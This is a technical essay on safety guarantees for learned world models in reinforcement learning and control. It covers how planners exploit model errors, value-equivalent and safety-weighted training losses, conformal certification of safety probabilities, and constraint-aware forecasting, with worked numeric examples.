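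A simple environment reaches the limit exactly. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state where it receives nothing from then on. The safe action never causes a fall, and the risky action causes one with probability 0.01. If the model swaps the effects of the two actions and the horizon is 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while always taking the risky action is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the model.

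The lemma limits the regret of the model's best policy to $2B$, which for the first row of the table is 2 out of a possible return of 11. The tolerance does not limit regret, because when the model predicts nearly equal returns for two policies, the planner may pick the worse one even if the real gap exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Actual misrankings can be much smaller than the theorem allows. In a three-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several models on policies that act the same way in every state. One model with a worst error of $\delta = 0.81$ was exploitable only up to a tolerance of 0.66, although the theorem allows 8.79. Another had a lower $\delta$, 0.64, but was exploitable up to 4.35. A team therefore can't use $\delta$ to decide which of two models is easier to exploit.

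### What weighted training does to the guarantee

The paper doesn't analyse decision-aware training, but its formulas imply that lowering the error only where the loss has high weights need not lengthen the safe horizon, because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions. Suppose training cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 for 99% of states and actions and leaves the rest at 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is still 11 steps. If the error on the rest rises to 0.04, the horizon falls to 6, although the average error is far lower than before training.

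Weighted training could lengthen the horizon if the planner couldn't leave the weighted region. The same argument works for a smaller set of states and actions, as long as no permitted action leads out of it, either in reality or in the model. This requires a hard restriction on the planner's actions, and a policy prior isn't enough if a longer search can override it.

A model that is properly value equivalent for all policies is guaranteed to rank every policy correctly for its training reward. This holds even if wrong predictions about irrelevant details, such as background clouds, make $\delta$ equal to 1.

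Being right about only some policies gives no such protection. Unless the model preserves the whole ranking, the theorem implies that every neighbourhood of policies contains misranked pairs, even around a policy whose value the model has exactly right. Being right about every deterministic policy may not be enough either. Grimm and colleagues describe a three-state environment in which only a randomized policy can go back and forth between two of the states. Their model gives every deterministic policy its true value but gives this randomized policy the wrong one. A planner that returns a deterministic policy is safe from this error, but an agent that adds random exploration may not be. MuZero's errors on actions that its behaviour policy rarely took show how far trained models are from being right about all policies.

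For a finite list of plans, a team can check a weaker condition directly. If every plan's predicted return is within 0.5 of its real return, the plan with the highest predicted return has a regret of at most 1. Checking this requires running each plan in the real environment or a reliable simulator, and the guarantee doesn't cover plans outside the list.

The exploitability results all assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that observes the state fully. The paper leaves continuous and partly hidden environments to later work. Extending the safe horizon to them is likely to be difficult, because $\delta$ doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. A deterministic model that predicts the square next to the right one has an error of 1, the same as one that predicts the far side of the map. If a robot's surroundings were divided into fine enough squares, even a very good model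 would have $\delta$ close to 1 and a safe horizon of about two steps.

### Ranking plans and certifying a limit

A correct ranking of plans isn't enough for a safety check, which must determine whether a plan crosses a limit. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and the planner ranks plans higher the further they keep the robot away.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Ranking | Limit |
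|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | | Plan 1 breaks it |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Correct | Wrongly approves plan 1 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Wrong | Correct |

Model A is safe as long as the planner is free to choose plan 3. If something blocks plans 2 and 3, the check approves plan 1 and the robot comes too close. The 0.2-metre error is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect comparisons between plans. Training that depends only on those comparisons, as SPO+ does when it leaves the overall cost level free, does not penalize the error.

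Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which plans are permissible, which is safest, or how small the safety margin is. Both models in the table have decision-critical errors, although each would pass a test that covered only the other's weak point. The survey recommends stating which relation changed, for which planner, and over what horizon.

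Value-based training can also produce a model that leaves out a hazard the reward ignores, such as a candle that a delivery robot can knock over without losing reward. More recordings of falling candles won't help, because the loss doesn't penalize confusing a standing candle with a fallen one. Likelihood training at least treats the candle as part of the state.

A model can predict the correct expected return and still miss a hazard, even one that lowers the reward. For example, it may predict a certain return of 5 when the true return is equally likely to be 0 or 10. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a properly value-equivalent model supports exact planning only for risk measures that depend only on the expected return. Such a model may lack the information needed to limit the worst 5% of outcomes, for example.

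One remedy is to have the model predict a second quantity, which is 1 at the step where a limit is first crossed and 0 at every other step. The expected undiscounted sum of this quantity is the probability of crossing the limit. A model that is value equivalent for this quantity as well as for the reward gives the right probability for every policy it covers. However, the developer has to name the hazard beforehand, and the data have to include some crossings or near misses.

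### Weighting errors by the safety requirement

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, put the safety limits directly into the model's loss. They write each limit as $\bar h_i(s) + b_i \leq 0$ and multiply the squared error in state variable $j$ by

$$w_j = \prod_i \left( 1 + \frac{|\partial \bar h_i / \partial s_j|}{|b_i|} \right)$$

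If a cart's position must stay below 2 metres and its pole's angle below 0.2 radians, the weights are 1.5 for the position and 6 for the angle. The velocities keep a weight of 1, so this loss still includes variables that have no limits.

Ma and colleagues describe the weighting as heuristic. It may raise the unweighted error and lower the reward, which they accept in exchange for safety. They report that it improved verified safety in their ablations. The weights depend on the choice of units. If the angle is measured in degrees, its limit is about 11.5 and its weight drops from 6 to about 1.09. A velocity error can matter as much as an angle error because it becomes an angle error one step later.

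The guarantee comes from a separate step called conformal prediction. The team runs the finished policy in the real environment 1,000 times and records how far the model's predictions are from the real states. It then sets margins around the predictions that are wide enough for 90% of runs. A new starting state passes if no state within the margins crosses a limit at any step. From $N$ new starting states, the team computes

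$$P(\text{safe}) \geq \left( \frac{\text{number that pass}}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}} \right)(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$$

where $\alpha = 0.1$ is the share of runs allowed outside the margins and $\beta = 0.05$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With the paper's 2,000 starting states, the bound is at most about 83%, even if every one of them passes. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from each starting state separately. Ordinary conformal prediction promises it only on average, so the misses could be concentrated in the most dangerous states.

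These margins come from the paths of the policy that the team wants to certify, so unlike an error rate from old recordings, they can reflect model errors that the planner exploits but the recordings don't show. But the team has to repeat the runs whenever the policy, the planner's search budget or the distribution of starting states changes. It also has to carry out 1,000 runs before it knows whether the policy is safe. If none of those runs crosses a limit, counting them is enough to show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such runs will, which is a much stronger claim than 83%. So the model is mainly useful for assessing each starting state individually and for training the policy, with its margins used as a loss.

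On the pole-balancing task, none of the five rival methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while this method kept a high verified probability of safety through at least 50. In two drone tasks, two rivals had guarantees over similarly long horizons, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place, which earned very little reward. These comparisons test the whole method, including a policy trained to stay within the limits, so the results can't be attributed to the weighted model loss alone.

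The weighted loss treats errors in both directions alike. Overestimating by 0.1 metres the distance at which the robot will pass a person can cause an accident, while underestimating it only makes the robot more cautious. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2023) trains a barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones, with a loss that usually penalizes calling an unsafe state safe more heavily than the reverse.

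### Forecasting the constraints themselves

In problems with a single decision, the uncertain quantity may be part of a constraint. For example, a firm may not know how much its parcels weigh when it loads the van. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) trains forecasts of such quantities with separate losses for the two ways the forecasts can fail.

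Write each constraint as $g_i(x) \leq 0$, let $\hat g_i$ be its forecast version, and let $m$ be a safety margin. In simplified form, without the smoothing they use in training, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{infeasible}} = \sum_{i \text{ violated}} \max\big(0,\; m - \hat g_i(\hat x)\big) \qquad \ell_{\text{too strict}} = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; m + \hat g_i(x^{*})\big)$$

where $\hat x$ is the decision made with the forecast and $x^{*}$ is the best feasible decision. Only constraints that $\hat x$ violates in reality enter the first sum.

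Suppose the van can carry 10 units, and a parcel that weighs 12 is forecast to weigh 9. The firm loads the parcel and overloads the van. With $m = 1$, the first loss is 1 − (9 − 10) = 2, and it reaches zero once the forecast is at least 11. Now suppose another parcel weighs 8 and belongs in the best load, but is forecast to weigh 11. The second loss is 1 + (11 − 10) = 2, and it reaches zero once the forecast is at most 9.

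Training minimizes $\alpha$ times the first loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the forecasts could become so strict that the van leaves empty, much as the drones stayed in place. Mandi and colleagues tested the method on choosing items for a load with three capacity limits and on buying ores to make brass. The table shows the share of decisions that broke a constraint.

| What the model forecasts | Squared-error training | Two losses, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
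|---|---|---|
| Item weights | 33% | 6% |
| Capacities | 60% | 4% |
| Metal content of ores | 53% | 18% |

Regret was higher with $\alpha = 0.8$. The regret figures count only decisions that broke no constraint, so they can make a method look better than it is if most of its decisions break one.

The method shifts errors towards caution, which helps when overloading is dangerous, but it makes the forecasts less reliable as estimates of weight. It also provides no guarantee, since 18% of the ore purchases still contained too little metal. The experiments don't test an obvious alternative, training on squared error and adding a fixed safety margin to each forecast. A team should try that first because it keeps the original forecast available for other uses.

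### Keeping safety out of the model's loss

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains the dynamics model without a safety requirement, then trains a controller to imitate examples, and finally trains a safety barrier that constrains the controller's actions at run time. It freezes each part before training the next, so safety and accuracy don't compete in one loss, and engineers can test each part against its own criterion. However, the barrier learns from emergency manoeuvres simulated in the dynamics model, so if the model overestimates braking performance, the barrier will let the machine get too close to obstacles.

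Whichever approach it takes, a team should directly test the predicted probability of crossing a limit. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) compares a model's predicted safety probabilities for 1,000 controls with estimates from 100 simulated runs of each. Relaxing the safety rules for data collection made the predictions more accurate, because the data then covered more of the possible controls. A cautious team therefore has to certify its limits with a model trained on little data from near them. Detecting rare failures also takes far more than 100 runs per control. If a control fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 100 will contain no failure about 90% of the time.
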